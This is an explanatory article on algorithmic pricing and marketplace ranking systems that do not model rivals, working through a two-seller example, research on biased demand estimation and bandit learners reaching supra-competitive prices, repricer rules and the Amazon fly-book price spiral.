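# Pricing and ranking algorithms that do not model their rivals: how they go wrong and what human oversight can catch

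## How automated pricing and ranking work, and what they leave out

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices, often in real time, from data such as past sales, stock levels and competitors' prices. Airlines and hotels have priced this way for decades, and online retailers, ticket sellers and ride-hailing firms now do it too. The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) reports that over 60 companies offer algorithmic pricing services in Canada. Ranking algorithms determine the order in which a marketplace or search engine shows its items, and therefore which items most people look at.

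A seller's sales depend on what other sellers charge, and an item's rank depends on what other makers have done to their items. Many pricing and ranking systems nevertheless contain no model of these rivals. Strategic awareness is a system's use of a model of how rivals choose and how they will respond to its actions. A system can have plenty of data about rivals but very little strategic awareness, because a list of yesterday's prices does not include the reasons for them or what rivals will charge tomorrow.

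### Four kinds of system

One common type of pricing software forecasts demand from data, compares possible prices against a goal such as revenue or market share, and applies the best one. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) lists prices, volumes, inventory and customer responsiveness among the inputs.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reduce this design to a loop. After each period the seller fits a straight line, sales = a + b × price (with b negative), to its whole history. On that line, revenue (price × sales) is highest at a price of −a/(2b). The seller charges that price plus a small random perturbation, records its sales, and fits the line again. The perturbation varies the price, because a seller that always charged nearly the same price would learn almost nothing about the slope.

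Wu and Zeevi model two types of seller. An oblivious seller's algorithm estimates demand from only the seller's own prices and sales. An informed seller's algorithm also includes a term for each rival's price. When rivals' prices happen to move with an oblivious seller's price, its algorithm attributes their effects on demand to that seller's price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

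A repricer is software that changes a seller's price by a fixed rule when rivals' prices change, without estimating anything. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version modelled on a commercial dashboard. The user picks a starting price, one rule for periods when the seller holds the featured offer, and another for periods when it does not. The featured offer is the one seller's offer that a marketplace attaches to its main purchase button; Amazon's was long called the Buy Box. Each rule can keep the current price, set a fixed one, or move a chosen amount away from the seller's own price or the rival's. A last setting determines what happens at the upper and lower price limits. With only nine permitted prices, these settings allow 67,068 distinct strategies. The software does not infer the rival's rule, though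 the user may well try to when choosing the settings.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) focuses on programs that learn by trial and error and whose only feedback is the profit from the price they charged, not what another price would have earned. These are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machine. They have to divide their rounds between exploring prices they have rarely tried and exploiting the price that has done best so far.

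Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, ran a program of this type, called EXP3, on a real online marketplace. The program could price two or four cents below the lowest offer on the page, match it, or price two or four cents above it. Each round it chose one of these five moves at random, favouring those that had paid well in earlier rounds. It split 10% of the probability evenly across all five so that none dropped out.

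Researchers often judge these programs by regret, the gap between what an algorithm earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The hindsight calculation assumes that rivals would have charged the same prices whatever the algorithm chose, so an algorithm can have low regret without modelling how rivals respond to its prices.

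Much of the academic work on algorithmic pricing uses Q-learning, which adds a memory of past prices. In the version most pricing studies use, the program observes the last period's prices and, for each combination of them, learns to estimate the immediate and later profit from each price it could set next.

Rankers take in a search query or a product page, the attributes of the candidate items, and records of what earlier visitors clicked and bought. They score each item, usually by predicting its relevance or the chance of a sale, and sort by that score. The records cover items as they were at the time, so they don't show what makers will change after working out which attributes the score rewards. A platform can take such responses into account when it designs its ranking rules. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, studied rules that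 give extra exposure to sellers who cut their prices. Its experiments with Q-learning sellers suggest that a well-chosen rule can meaningfully benefit consumers.

### A market with two sellers

Some numbers make it possible to say when a price is too high or too low. Take two sellers of similar but not identical products, with no costs. Each sells 2.5 units, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times the rival's price:

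q₁ = 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂, and likewise for the second seller.

A seller that raises its price by 1 sells one fewer unit. If its rival raises its price by 1, the seller sells 0.4 more units, because some of the rival's customers switch. Wu and Zeevi use the same values in their simulations.

The first seller's profit is p₁(2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂). Its slope with respect to p₁ is 2.5 − 2p₁ + 0.4p₂, and setting that to zero gives

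p₁ = 1.25 + 0.2p₂.

A seller's best response is the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. If a rival raises its price, the seller should raise its own by only a fifth as much.

At the Nash price, each seller is playing its best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing its price alone. The two sellers are alike, so both charge the same price p, and solving p = 1.25 + 0.2p gives p = 1.5625, or about 1.56. This is the competitive benchmark. If both sellers start at 2.08 and keep best-responding to each other's last price, their prices fall to 1.67, then 1.58, then 1.57, approaching 1.56.

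The joint-monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. If both charge p, each sells 2.5 − 0.6p, and their combined profit is 2p(2.5 − 0.6p), which peaks at p = 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08. Any price above the Nash price is supra-competitive, even if it is below 2.08.

| Situation | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
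| Nash | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Joint monopoly | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| First seller best-responds, second stays at the joint-monopoly price | 1.67 | 2.08 | 2.78 | 2.26 |
| Both price far too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Moving from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price makes customers pay a third more but raises the sellers' profits by less than 7%. That gain is also fragile, because either seller can earn 2.78 by cutting its price to 1.67 while the other keeps charging the joint-monopoly price.

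### When a ranking decides who gets the sale

In the example, a small price cut wins a small number of customers, but it can win many more when the marketplace features one seller's offer. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, cite an estimate that more than 80% of Amazon transactions go through the featured offer. Nobody outside the company knows the exact rule for choosing the seller, though a low price and good reviews clearly help. On the marketplace where Bramante ran his tests, a seller whose price was lower than all the others almost always got the featured slot, and sellers with equal prices split it nearly evenly.

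Under such a rule, a one-cent cut can take nearly all of a rival's sales. If the two sellers above offered the same product and the cheaper one always won, undercutting would be profitable at every price above cost, and the Nash price would fall from 1.56 to roughly zero. Sellers with the same costs can therefore face quite different competitive benchmarks depending on how the platform ranks them. A demand model that fits a smooth curve to past sales will miss the jump at the price where the slot switches from one seller to the other.

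*Algorithmic Assortment Curation*, an empirical study of a buy box's introduction, found that prices fell and average quality rose where competition for the slot was intense, but the marketplace also became more concentrated.

### Ignoring, reacting, anticipating

Pricing systems fall into three grades by how much they account for rivals. A system in the lowest grade ignores rivals and sets its price from its own record alone. Examples are the oblivious seller and a bandit algorithm that receives only its own profit as feedback. Rivals' prices still affect the system's sales, but it treats those effects as noise or as a change in customers' tastes.

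A reacting system takes rivals' latest prices as given and responds to them. Repricers do this by rule. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that large online retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly to the price changes of slower rivals. Wu and Zeevi's informed seller is more refined because it calculates a best response to a forecast of rivals' prices. But it treats that forecast as fixed and does not account for how rivals will change their prices in response to its own.

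Anticipating systems do account for how a rival will respond. Suppose the first seller in the example knows that the second will always best-respond. It can put the second seller's rule, 1.25 + 0.2p₁, into its own demand, which becomes 3 − 0.92p₁. Its best price is then 1.63, and the second seller responds with 1.58. The first seller earns 2.446 instead of 2.441, while the second earns 2.484. In this example, anticipating a rival that best-responds adds very little to the first seller's profit, and the rival gets most of the benefit.

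Anticipating a rival's next price can help a seller a great deal against a mechanical rule. Bramante set up two seller accounts, stocked them, and gave one a rule that undercut the cheapest rival down to a floor. Prices on the marketplace took five or ten minutes to change, so the undercutter was always responding to a price that its opponent could already have changed. The anticipating strategy, used by the other account, exploited this delay by cutting its price each time by one cent more than the undercutter was about to. When it reached the floor of 2.00, it went back up to the ceiling of 2.65, and the undercutter followed. Raising one's price at intervals so that rivals' repricers follow is called resetting. The anticipating strategy held the featured offer about 86.5% of the time.

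Bramante then gave the same task to a commercial repricer that its vendor advertised as artificial intelligence. The repricer held the featured offer less than half the time, worse than the simple rule it was competing against. EXP3, the five-move learner, stayed above half and was still improving when the test ended. The test covered only one vendor's product for about a day and a half, and Bramante grants that the software may have needed longer to learn. He had also set it to maximise profit, which is not quite the same as maximising its time as the featured offer. Still, the label "AI" is apparently poor evidence that a pricing product takes its rivals' behaviour into account.

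Q-learning does not fit neatly into any of the three grades. It has no explicit model of rivals, but because it takes later profits into account, it can learn over many rounds how rivals tend to respond to a given price.

### What sellers can buy

Calzolari and Hanspach surveyed the market for these tools in October 2021. They found 185 products from 130 firms, all able to change prices without a person approving each change. The survey relies on what vendors claim on their websites and in trial accounts. It leaves out software that large retailers write for themselves, so it describes what an ordinary online seller could buy.

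Vendors advertised 101 of the 185 products as using AI, but only 50 as self-learning and 74 as learning demand. Half could target or exclude particular competitors, and 58 tracked rivals' stock, which lets a seller raise its price when a competitor runs out. Vendors advertised only 10 as based on game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how rivals respond to each other. When they mentioned game theory, they often meant avoiding price wars.

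Most of the pricing rules are simple. One product lets a seller stay five euros above its cheapest competitor as long as a minimum margin holds. Others undercut competitors by a set amount and periodically return to a high price, a practice Musolff also describes in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Vendors promised "instant" price changes for 21 of the 50 products with a stated repricing speed, though Calzolari and Hanspach note that Amazon limits how often prices can change.

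Small sellers can afford the basic tools. Among tools with posted fees, the median monthly fee for a shop with ten items was 197 euros for those priced in euros and 75 dollars for those priced in dollars. Amazon's own rule-based repricer is free. For a large shop, tools marketed as AI or self-learning cost about six times as much on average as simpler ones.

It is harder to establish how many sellers use pricing algorithms. Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. Calzolari and Hanspach point to later work suggesting that more than half of sellers on Bol.com, the largest marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, might use them. Hillenbrand and colleagues document that since 2021 vendors have added ready-made strategies, advice from language models and warnings about price wars.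 They also report that simple rules remain far more common in online retail than learning algorithms, which suggests that most sellers' software reacts to rivals without anticipating what they will do.

### Who can be harmed

The system's errors may hurt the firm running it rather than its customers. If faulty estimates lead both sellers in the example to charge 1.00, each loses more than a fifth of its Nash profit, while customers benefit from the low price. In the long-run outcomes that Wu and Zeevi derive, oblivious sellers earn less than they would at the Nash price.

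Customers lose when the error raises the price instead. At a price of 2.08, they pay a third more than at the Nash price and buy a fifth less. The law article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that ordinary features of pricing algorithms can push prices above the competitive level without collusion. This matters legally because competition law is mostly designed to catch sellers who coordinate to keep prices up.

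Algorithmic pricing can raise prices in some markets and lower them in others. Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, followed around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com for more than two months. Prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed in a market with a moderate number of sellers. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers lowered the price of the featured offer. They also charged less where they had no competitors. Wieting and Sapi attribute this to human managers being unable to adjust so many prices by hand. Bichler and colleagues found that most bandit algorithms in their simulations settled at or near the Nash price. The exceptions occurred mainly when a small number of sellers all ran the same version of certain algorithms.

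Honest competitors can be worse off even if prices stay low. A seller with a better product may lose the featured offer to one that has focused on whatever the ranking rewards, and a small shop may face a larger one whose software it cannot afford. Calzolari and Hanspach suggest a partial remedy for the small shop, which is to run a cheap rule that copies the price changes of a rival with expensive software. The shop saves the subscription fee, but its prices then depend on the rival's.

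## Learning demand from one's own sales alone

An oblivious seller's algorithm leaves rivals' prices out of its demand estimate. This omission can be harmless, cost the sellers money, or lead them unintentionally to charge the joint-monopoly price. The outcome depends largely on how closely the sellers' prices have moved together in the past.

In the loop described earlier, the algorithm refits a line to the seller's own prices and sales each period, then charges the price that would earn the most if the line were accurate. Some versions keep adding small random changes to the price, while others stop experimenting after an opening phase.

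### How the bias arises

In the two-seller example, the first seller sells 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂ units. Suppose it has tried prices of 1.50 and 1.60 while its rival charged 1.55 both times. It sold 1.62 units at the lower price and 1.52 at the higher one. The line through those two points is sales = 3.12 − price. Revenue on that line peaks at a price of 1.56, which is the best response to a rival charging 1.55.

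Now suppose the rival also charged 1.50 in the first period and 1.60 in the second. The first seller's sales were 1.60 and then 1.54. Raising its price by 0.10 seems to have reduced its sales by 0.06 units instead of 0.10, because the rival's increase sent it some customers. The line is now sales = 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and revenue peaks at 2.08, the joint-monopoly price.

If the rival runs the same software on the same kind of data, it also moves to 2.08. Each seller then sells 1.25 units, exactly as its line predicted, so neither sees any sign of an error. If the rival had stayed at 1.55, the first seller would have sold only 1.04 units at its new price, and its next line would have been steeper.

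The general rule uses one number, r, for the co-movement of the two prices. If the rival's price has tended to be half a unit higher whenever the seller's own price was one unit higher, r is 0.5. (Formally, r is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price.) The fitted slope is then

true own-price slope + cross-price effect × r = −1 + 0.4r.

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. A positive r makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Wu and Zeevi also include a term for random variation in demand. That term fades only if the seller's own price keeps varying enough.

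The fitted intercept changes too. It equals 2.5 + 0.4 × (rival's average price − r × own average price). Suppose both sellers have settled at the same price p and have the same r. The revenue-maximising price on each seller's line must then be p itself:

p = [2.5 + 0.4(1 − r)p] / [2(1 − 0.4r)], which gives p = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r).

| r | Fitted slope | Price at which both sellers rest | Units each sells | Each seller's profit |
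|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.4 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 (Nash) | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 (joint monopoly) | 1.25 | 2.60 |

When the two sellers' prices do not move together, ignoring the rival does no harm. The intercept of each seller's estimated demand curve includes the effect of the rival's average price, so each seller in effect best-responds to that average, and both arrive at the Nash price.

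The table is only an illustration, because it holds r fixed. In a real market, the prices that the two algorithms have charged determine r. For this reason, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020), who work through the cases r = 0 and r = 1 in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*, call the resulting intuition "almost correct". The harder problem is to work out which value of r the sellers' pricing will produce.

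### Many possible resting prices

Some specialists in revenue management had conjectured that a model that leaves out rivals would do well enough, because data from a competitive market already reflect competition. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) examined this conjecture for two sellers with linear demand and found that the outcome depends on what the sellers know beforehand.

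Prices converge to the Nash price if each seller knows its true slope and estimates only the intercept, but to the joint-monopoly price if each knows the intercept and estimates only the slope. The example shows how the second result arises. Whenever both sellers charge the same price p, each sells 2.5 − 0.6p, so a seller that treats 2.5 as its known intercept will estimate a slope of −0.6, whatever p is.

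Sellers usually know neither number, and in that case Cooper and colleagues found many possible prices at which the algorithms could settle. For each one, the researchers could construct a short opening history after which prices never change again. In the example, suppose the first seller charges 1.89, 1.79 and 1.69 in the first three periods while the second charges 1.89, 1.69 and 1.79. Both average 1.79, and r is 0.5 for each. If demand has no random component, both algorithms choose 1.79 in the fourth period. The new observation is exactly at the average, so it changes neither r nor the line, and both algorithms choose 1.79 in every later period too.

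*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for the range of such resting prices when the sellers are alike. With the example's numbers, the range runs from 1.25 to 2.08, the ends of the table. Cooper and colleagues point out that sellers can earn more at some resting prices than at the Nash price. But a carefully built history proves only that a price can last once sellers reach it. It does not show where sellers with an ordinary history will end up.

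### Bandit learners that fall into step

Co-movement can also arise in algorithms that fit no demand line. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each ran a UCB ("upper confidence bound") bandit algorithm. UCB tracks the average profit from each permitted price, adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. A seller with no rivals is guaranteed to find its best price this way.

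The simulated sellers could choose among 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00, with a Nash price of 0.40 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.80. Hansen and colleagues ran the algorithms for two million periods, looked at the last thousand periods, and varied how much random noise obscured each period's profit. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price when there was a lot of noise and from the joint-monopoly price when there was very little. The share of runs in which the two sellers' prices ended within one cent of each other rose from 3% in the noisiest setting to 69% in the least noisy.

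The mechanism is simplest with two prices, high and low, and no noise. UCB tries each price once in the first two rounds. The two sellers then have identical records, whether they tried the prices in the same order or in opposite orders. In opposite orders, each has charged the high price against a low one and the low price against a high one. Both sellers run the same deterministic algorithm on the same records, so they choose the same price from the third round on. Each then sees only what it earns when both prices are high or both are low, and it earns more when both are high. Neither collects further evidence about what undercutting would earn. Noise disrupts this matching by giving the sellers different records.

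Two further simulations support this explanation. When both sellers used a simpler algorithm that picked a random price 1% of the time, prices stayed at the Nash level however clear the profit signal was. When one seller ran UCB and the other matched its price in real time, prices reached the monopoly level however noisy the profit signal was.

It is less clear how much sellers must differ to prevent the problem. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, find that a small asymmetry or a little randomness, such as in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough. They add that two firms have a non-negligible chance of coding the same textbook bandit, since there are few to choose from. But Bichler and colleagues saw high prices disappear when sellers used different algorithms. These findings are compatible. A random tie-break matters only when two prices tie, whereas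 1% random pricing over two million periods gives each seller about 20,000 independent experiments.

Hansen and colleagues also re-analysed Amazon price data and argue that its correlations are consistent with their simulations. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because prices would also be correlated if repricers followed one another.

### How independent sellers become correlated

Identical bandit algorithms move their prices together because they follow the same rules. Baek and colleagues found that prices can also become correlated among sellers that fit a line to their own sales data, even if their early prices are independent.

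In their model, each seller starts with a batch of random prices around its own average. These could represent the years when a manager set prices by hand. The sellers then switch to the loop and never deliberately experiment again. Baek and colleagues let both phases grow long and used a differential equation to track the running averages and covariances of the prices.

Suppose both sellers in the example began with prices scattered around 1.20, well below the Nash price. Their prices were independent, so r starts at zero and both lines have the correct slope. Each algorithm therefore charges the best response to the rival's average, 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.49. Both sellers' histories now include a simultaneous rise from about 1.20 to 1.49, so r becomes positive and the fitted lines flatten. The next prices are higher still, which adds to this shared movement. Baek and colleagues prove that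 this pattern sustains itself, because once every seller is pricing above its own past average, no seller can be the first to drop back below its average.

A shared fall in prices has a similar effect. If both sellers began around 1.80, both would first cut to 1.61. Because the two would again move together, prices would stop falling before they reached 1.56.

Under the theorem, long-run prices end above the Nash price whenever every seller's early average price lies on the same side of its best response to the others' early averages. Early averages of 1.20 and 1.30 meet this condition, and so do 1.80 and 2.00. Early averages of 1.30 and 1.90 do not, because the first seller would raise its price and the second would cut. In a two-seller market, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of early averages meet the condition.

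Early prices probably cluster in practice, since firms tend to experiment near the going rate. Baek and colleagues model this by drawing two sellers' average prices at random from a band around the Nash price and placing all other sellers' averages between them. With the example's demand, the condition then holds at least 40% of the time for two sellers, rising to about 44% for very many. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulated market of ten sellers, the average final price was above the Nash price for 78.6% of the bands they tried, and when it was below, it was still close to the Nash price.

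How much prices rise depends on the sellers' early prices. Baek and colleagues worked this out for sellers that all have the same average early price, in the limit where early prices barely vary and the loop runs for a very long time. If that average lies between the Nash and joint-monopoly prices, the final price equals it. If it lies above the joint-monopoly price, or even below the Nash price, the final price is the joint-monopoly price, unless a maximum price set by people stops it sooner.

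When sellers start near the Nash price, the prices they end up at are unpredictable. In one set of 2,500 simulated runs, both sellers began at 0.66 in a market where the Nash price was 0.667 and the joint-monopoly price was 1. The runs differed only by chance in their early data, but about a quarter stayed near the Nash price and the rest rose close to the monopoly price.

### Simulated rents in Boston

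Baek and colleagues then tested the loop in a more realistic setting, a simulation of the rental market in central Boston. They used survey data on 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households, with estimates of renters' preferences from an earlier study by Calder-Wang and Kim. Each rental acted as a separate firm, with software that tracked only that rental's rents and demand. Demand followed a curve instead of a straight line, and rentals differed in quality and cost.

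After 50 periods of experimenting and 450 of the loop, the median rent was above the Nash level for most of the starting points tested, which ranged from 20% below that level to 30% above it. Even the 10th-percentile rent was above it, except when experiments centred on roughly the Nash level. Rents were already above the Nash level after five periods of the loop, and most of the rise came within the first 50. For comparison, a single owner of all the rentals would have charged about 25% more than the Nash level.

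Much of this depends on the benchmark Baek and colleagues chose. They set each rental's costs so that the rents in the data were the Nash rents, which means the simulation can't show whether Boston's actual rents are too high. It does show that the mechanism still operates with curved demand and hundreds of dissimilar products. The simulation also used the same number of experimental periods and the same amount of random variation for every rental, which turns out to be an important assumption.

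### What changes when sellers keep experimenting

Wu and Zeevi studied sellers that never stop adding random changes to their prices, though the changes may shrink over time. They simulated 80,000 periods with the demand numbers from the example here. When the two sellers' random changes shrank at the same rate, most runs settled above the Nash price, some of them near the joint-monopoly price. When one seller's changes shrank much more slowly than the other's, the results clustered tightly around the Nash price.

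The difference arises because r is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. When a seller experiments a great deal, the variance of its price is large, so its r is close to zero and its slope is nearly right. The seller that experiments less has a small price variance, so its r can be large and its slope badly wrong.

The seller whose price has varied less can lose considerably. Suppose the second seller's price has had three times the variance of the first seller's, with r equal to 1.5 for the first seller and 0.5 for the second. If those values stayed fixed, the first seller's price would settle at 2.33 and the second's at 1.91. The first seller would earn 2.17, less than its Nash profit of 2.44, and the second would earn 2.91. Both prices would be well above the Nash price. The first seller's would be higher than even a monopoly would charge,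 and the seller would find no reason in its own records to cut it.

Wu and Zeevi prove a version of this for the long run. If one seller's price variation grows faster than everyone else's, its average shortfall against perfect best responses shrinks to zero, while the other sellers' shortfalls do not, apart from rare coincidences. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rivals, and Wu and Zeevi expect this to push all of them towards experiments that never shrink. If every seller keeps experimenting this way, and the experiments are strong enough to outweigh the bias, all prices converge to the Nash price. The proof seems to require much stronger experiments than are needed, since prices also converged in 18 simulated markets where the experiments were far weaker.

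Constant experiments reduce profit because most of the time the seller is charging something other than its best price. In the example, random price changes with a variance of 0.05 (typically about 0.22 up or down) cost a seller 0.05 of profit per period, or 2% of what it earns at the Nash price.

An informed seller avoids this cost because its regression includes the rival's price. Prices that move together therefore don't bias its estimate of how its own price affects demand, and it can let its experiments fade out. Wu and Zeevi compared revenues in a market with a stronger cross-price effect of 0.6, where each seller earns 3.19 at the Nash price. Two informed sellers earned 3.19 each. When an informed seller faced an oblivious one, they earned about 3.19 and 3.09 respectively. Two oblivious sellers earned 3.16 each with mild experiments and 2.99 each with strong ones.

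The informed seller's advantage was therefore about 3%, and it would grow with better forecasts. An informed seller that could predict its rival's next price exactly, including the random part, earned 3.41, which Wu and Zeevi treat as an upper limit. For a small shop, a gain of 3% may not cover the cost of collecting rivals' prices.

### Why the two 2026 papers reach different conclusions

The two papers describe the same mechanism. Baek and colleagues also find that more random variation in early prices moves the outcome closer to the Nash price, and Wu and Zeevi also find high prices when sellers' experiments fade at the same rate. The papers differ mainly in what sellers do after the opening phase. In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers stop experimenting, so the price movements they share soon outweigh the early variation. Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers keep varying their prices independently,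 which dilutes the shared movements until r is close to zero.

Other work also suggests that continued experiments matter. Baek and colleagues report that Light and Wang (2026) and Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) both found that prices reach the Nash level when line-fitting sellers keep running independent experiments. Prices went higher only when the sellers were linked, by correlated experiments in the first paper and by price imitation in the second. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) derived a stability condition under which line-fitting sellers are certain to converge to the Nash price. They found that prices can rise above it when experiments are correlated or when the sellers' algorithms update at different speeds. Wu and Zeevi showed that when experiments never shrink, the Nash price is the only resting point of the average dynamics, and small departures from it die out.

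Baek and colleagues take the loop as given, while Wu and Zeevi let sellers decide how much to experiment and whether to track rivals, and conclude that every seller does best to be informed. But an oblivious seller may never discover that it needs to experiment more, because it doesn't see how much its rival experiments and can't tell that its own slope is biased. Managers also have a reason to stop experimenting once prices look settled, since each experiment costs money. If oblivious sellers behave that way, Baek and colleagues' assumptions are closer to practice, but neither paper has data on how long real firms keep experimenting.

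### Whether the trap is for sellers or customers

When sellers' prices rise and fall together and vary by similar amounts, their customers bear the harm. At r = 0.5 in the example, customers pay 14% more than at the Nash price and buy 9% less, while each seller's profit rises by about 4%. These prices harm customers as much as the same prices reached through collusion would, although Wu and Zeevi describe them as "failures to learn" and not as collusion.

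Sellers lose when their prices have tended to move in opposite directions, because both then charge too little. They also lose a little if they never stop experimenting, though their customers then pay about the Nash price on average. A single seller is worst off when its price is steadier than its rival's, because it can then overprice so badly that it earns less than under ordinary competition. When that happens, its customers also lose and its rival gains.

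Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility that firms are "willfully misspecified", leaving rivals out of their models because they have noticed that this keeps prices high. Sellers could do this without contacting each other, and could easily defend it as a way to keep the software simple. Wu and Zeevi reply that this is a poor strategy, since an informed seller earns more than an oblivious one. But the oblivious sellers in their comparison pay for constant experiments.

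If two sellers that ignore each other's prices stop experimenting and settle at a price of 2.08, each earns 2.60. If one of them then started tracking the other's price, it could cut its own to 1.67 and earn 2.78 until its rival's algorithm reacted. But if competition then brought both prices down to the Nash level, it would earn 2.44, less than before it tracked its rival's price.

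## Rules that follow rivals' prices, and rivals who lead them

A seller that decides to track its rivals' prices usually buys a repricer and no longer needs to estimate demand. But a repricer follows a fixed, predictable rule, and a rival that works out the rule can move the seller's price up or down.

### Undercut, match and cycle

Most repricers offer variations on three rules. An undercut rule sets the price a fixed amount below the cheapest rival's, down to a minimum the seller chooses. A match rule copies the rival's price. A cycle rule also undercuts, but when that would take the price below the seller's minimum, it raises the price to a maximum (a reset) and starts undercutting again.

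Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a field study of these rules on Amazon, surveys the dashboards of leading repricers. All of them offered an undercut rule, and most offered a cycle rule. In at least two products, a seller can turn an undercut rule into a cycle rule by changing one menu setting to "use max price" when a rival goes below the seller's minimum.

How prices change depends on the combination of pricing rules that competing sellers use. The table covers the case where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets the featured offer.

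| First seller's rule | Second seller's rule | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Undercut | Undercut | Falls until one seller reaches its minimum |
| Match | Match | Stays where it started |
| Undercut | Cycle | Falls in small steps, jumps back up, and falls again |
| Cycle | Cycle | Falls to cost, in Musolff's model |

In the last row, neither seller ends up making a profit, even though both have a rule for raising prices. Each can gain by setting its whole price range slightly below the other's, so the two ranges fall together.

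Customers can be worse off when both sellers use match rules than under any other pair of rules. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller whose rival copies every price sells 2.5 − 0.6p units, because a price cut no longer attracts any of the rival's customers. Its most profitable price is then 2.08, the joint-monopoly price. Musolff notes that two matchers may reach that price quickly, and that their steady prices are hard to distinguish from competitive ones without good cost data.

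### When two rules run away

Some rules set a price as a multiple of the rival's. If the first seller charges *a* times the second's price and the second charges *b* times the first's, each full round of updates multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices fall towards the sellers' minimums if *a* × *b* is below 1, and rise until something stops them if it is above 1.

Prices can keep falling or rising even when both sellers' multipliers look reasonable. If one seller prices 2% below its rival and the other prices 1% above, the multipliers' product is 0.98 × 1.01 = 0.990, and prices fall by about 1% a round. If the second seller prices 5% above instead, the multipliers' product is 1.029, and prices double about every 24 rounds.

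The best-known case involved *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a researcher in his Berkeley laboratory went to buy a copy on Amazon in the spring of 2011. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, one at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95.

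Eisen watched the page and worked out both rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 26.8% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds would raise a price of $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, which agrees with the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on April 18.

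Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. It therefore needed a margin, and hoped its many good reviews would attract buyers despite the higher price.

On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the spiral had begun near those prices, it would have taken about 51 daily rounds to reach the peak, so perhaps nobody at either firm had looked at the listing for seven weeks. The correction may not have fixed the problem. The following Monday a new copy was priced at $976.98, according to RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), and Eisen thought the price was climbing again. One round a day would have raised it to only about $560.

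The pricing mainly harmed the two sellers, whose prices were too high for anyone to buy from them. A maximum price would have prevented this. Eisen and the people he talked to also saw how someone might exploit sellers whose next price could be predicted to five significant digits.

### What repricers did to prices on Amazon

Upward price spirals result from a chance combination of two particular multipliers. Switching on a repricer usually lowers prices, at least at first.

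Musolff used data from a company that sells repricing software to Amazon merchants, covering hundreds of thousands of products with up to twenty offers for each. To measure the effect of adoption, Musolff compared each offer before and after its seller activated the software, adjusting for changes that affected all offers on a given date. The main comparison uses 27,314 offers, most with activation dates between spring 2019 and spring 2020.

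The published abstract of *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that the adopter's price fell by 16.93% and the market price by 9.67%. According to the online appendix, the adopter's price dropped by about 7% on the first day, while the lowest price on the product page stayed the same. The software had only brought the adopter down to the level of its cheapest rivals. The adopter's share of time as the featured offer rose by about 6 percentage points, from a base of 26%. Over the next two months, rivals lowered their prices too, and the lowest price on the page fell by about 9%.

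Prices showed no downward trend in the two weeks before activation, which makes it less likely that sellers bought the software because their market was already collapsing. Whether adopters made more money is less clear. Musolff could see sales and costs for a subset of 4,035 offers, and both sales and profits on these appear to have fallen after activation. But these sellers were unusual in that their prices hardly changed after adoption, and Musolff cautions against generalizing from them.

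Customers gain from this stage, and the adopter's rivals lose. The adopter's advantage depends on its rivals seldom changing their prices. Once they use undercut rules too, every seller's margin shrinks.

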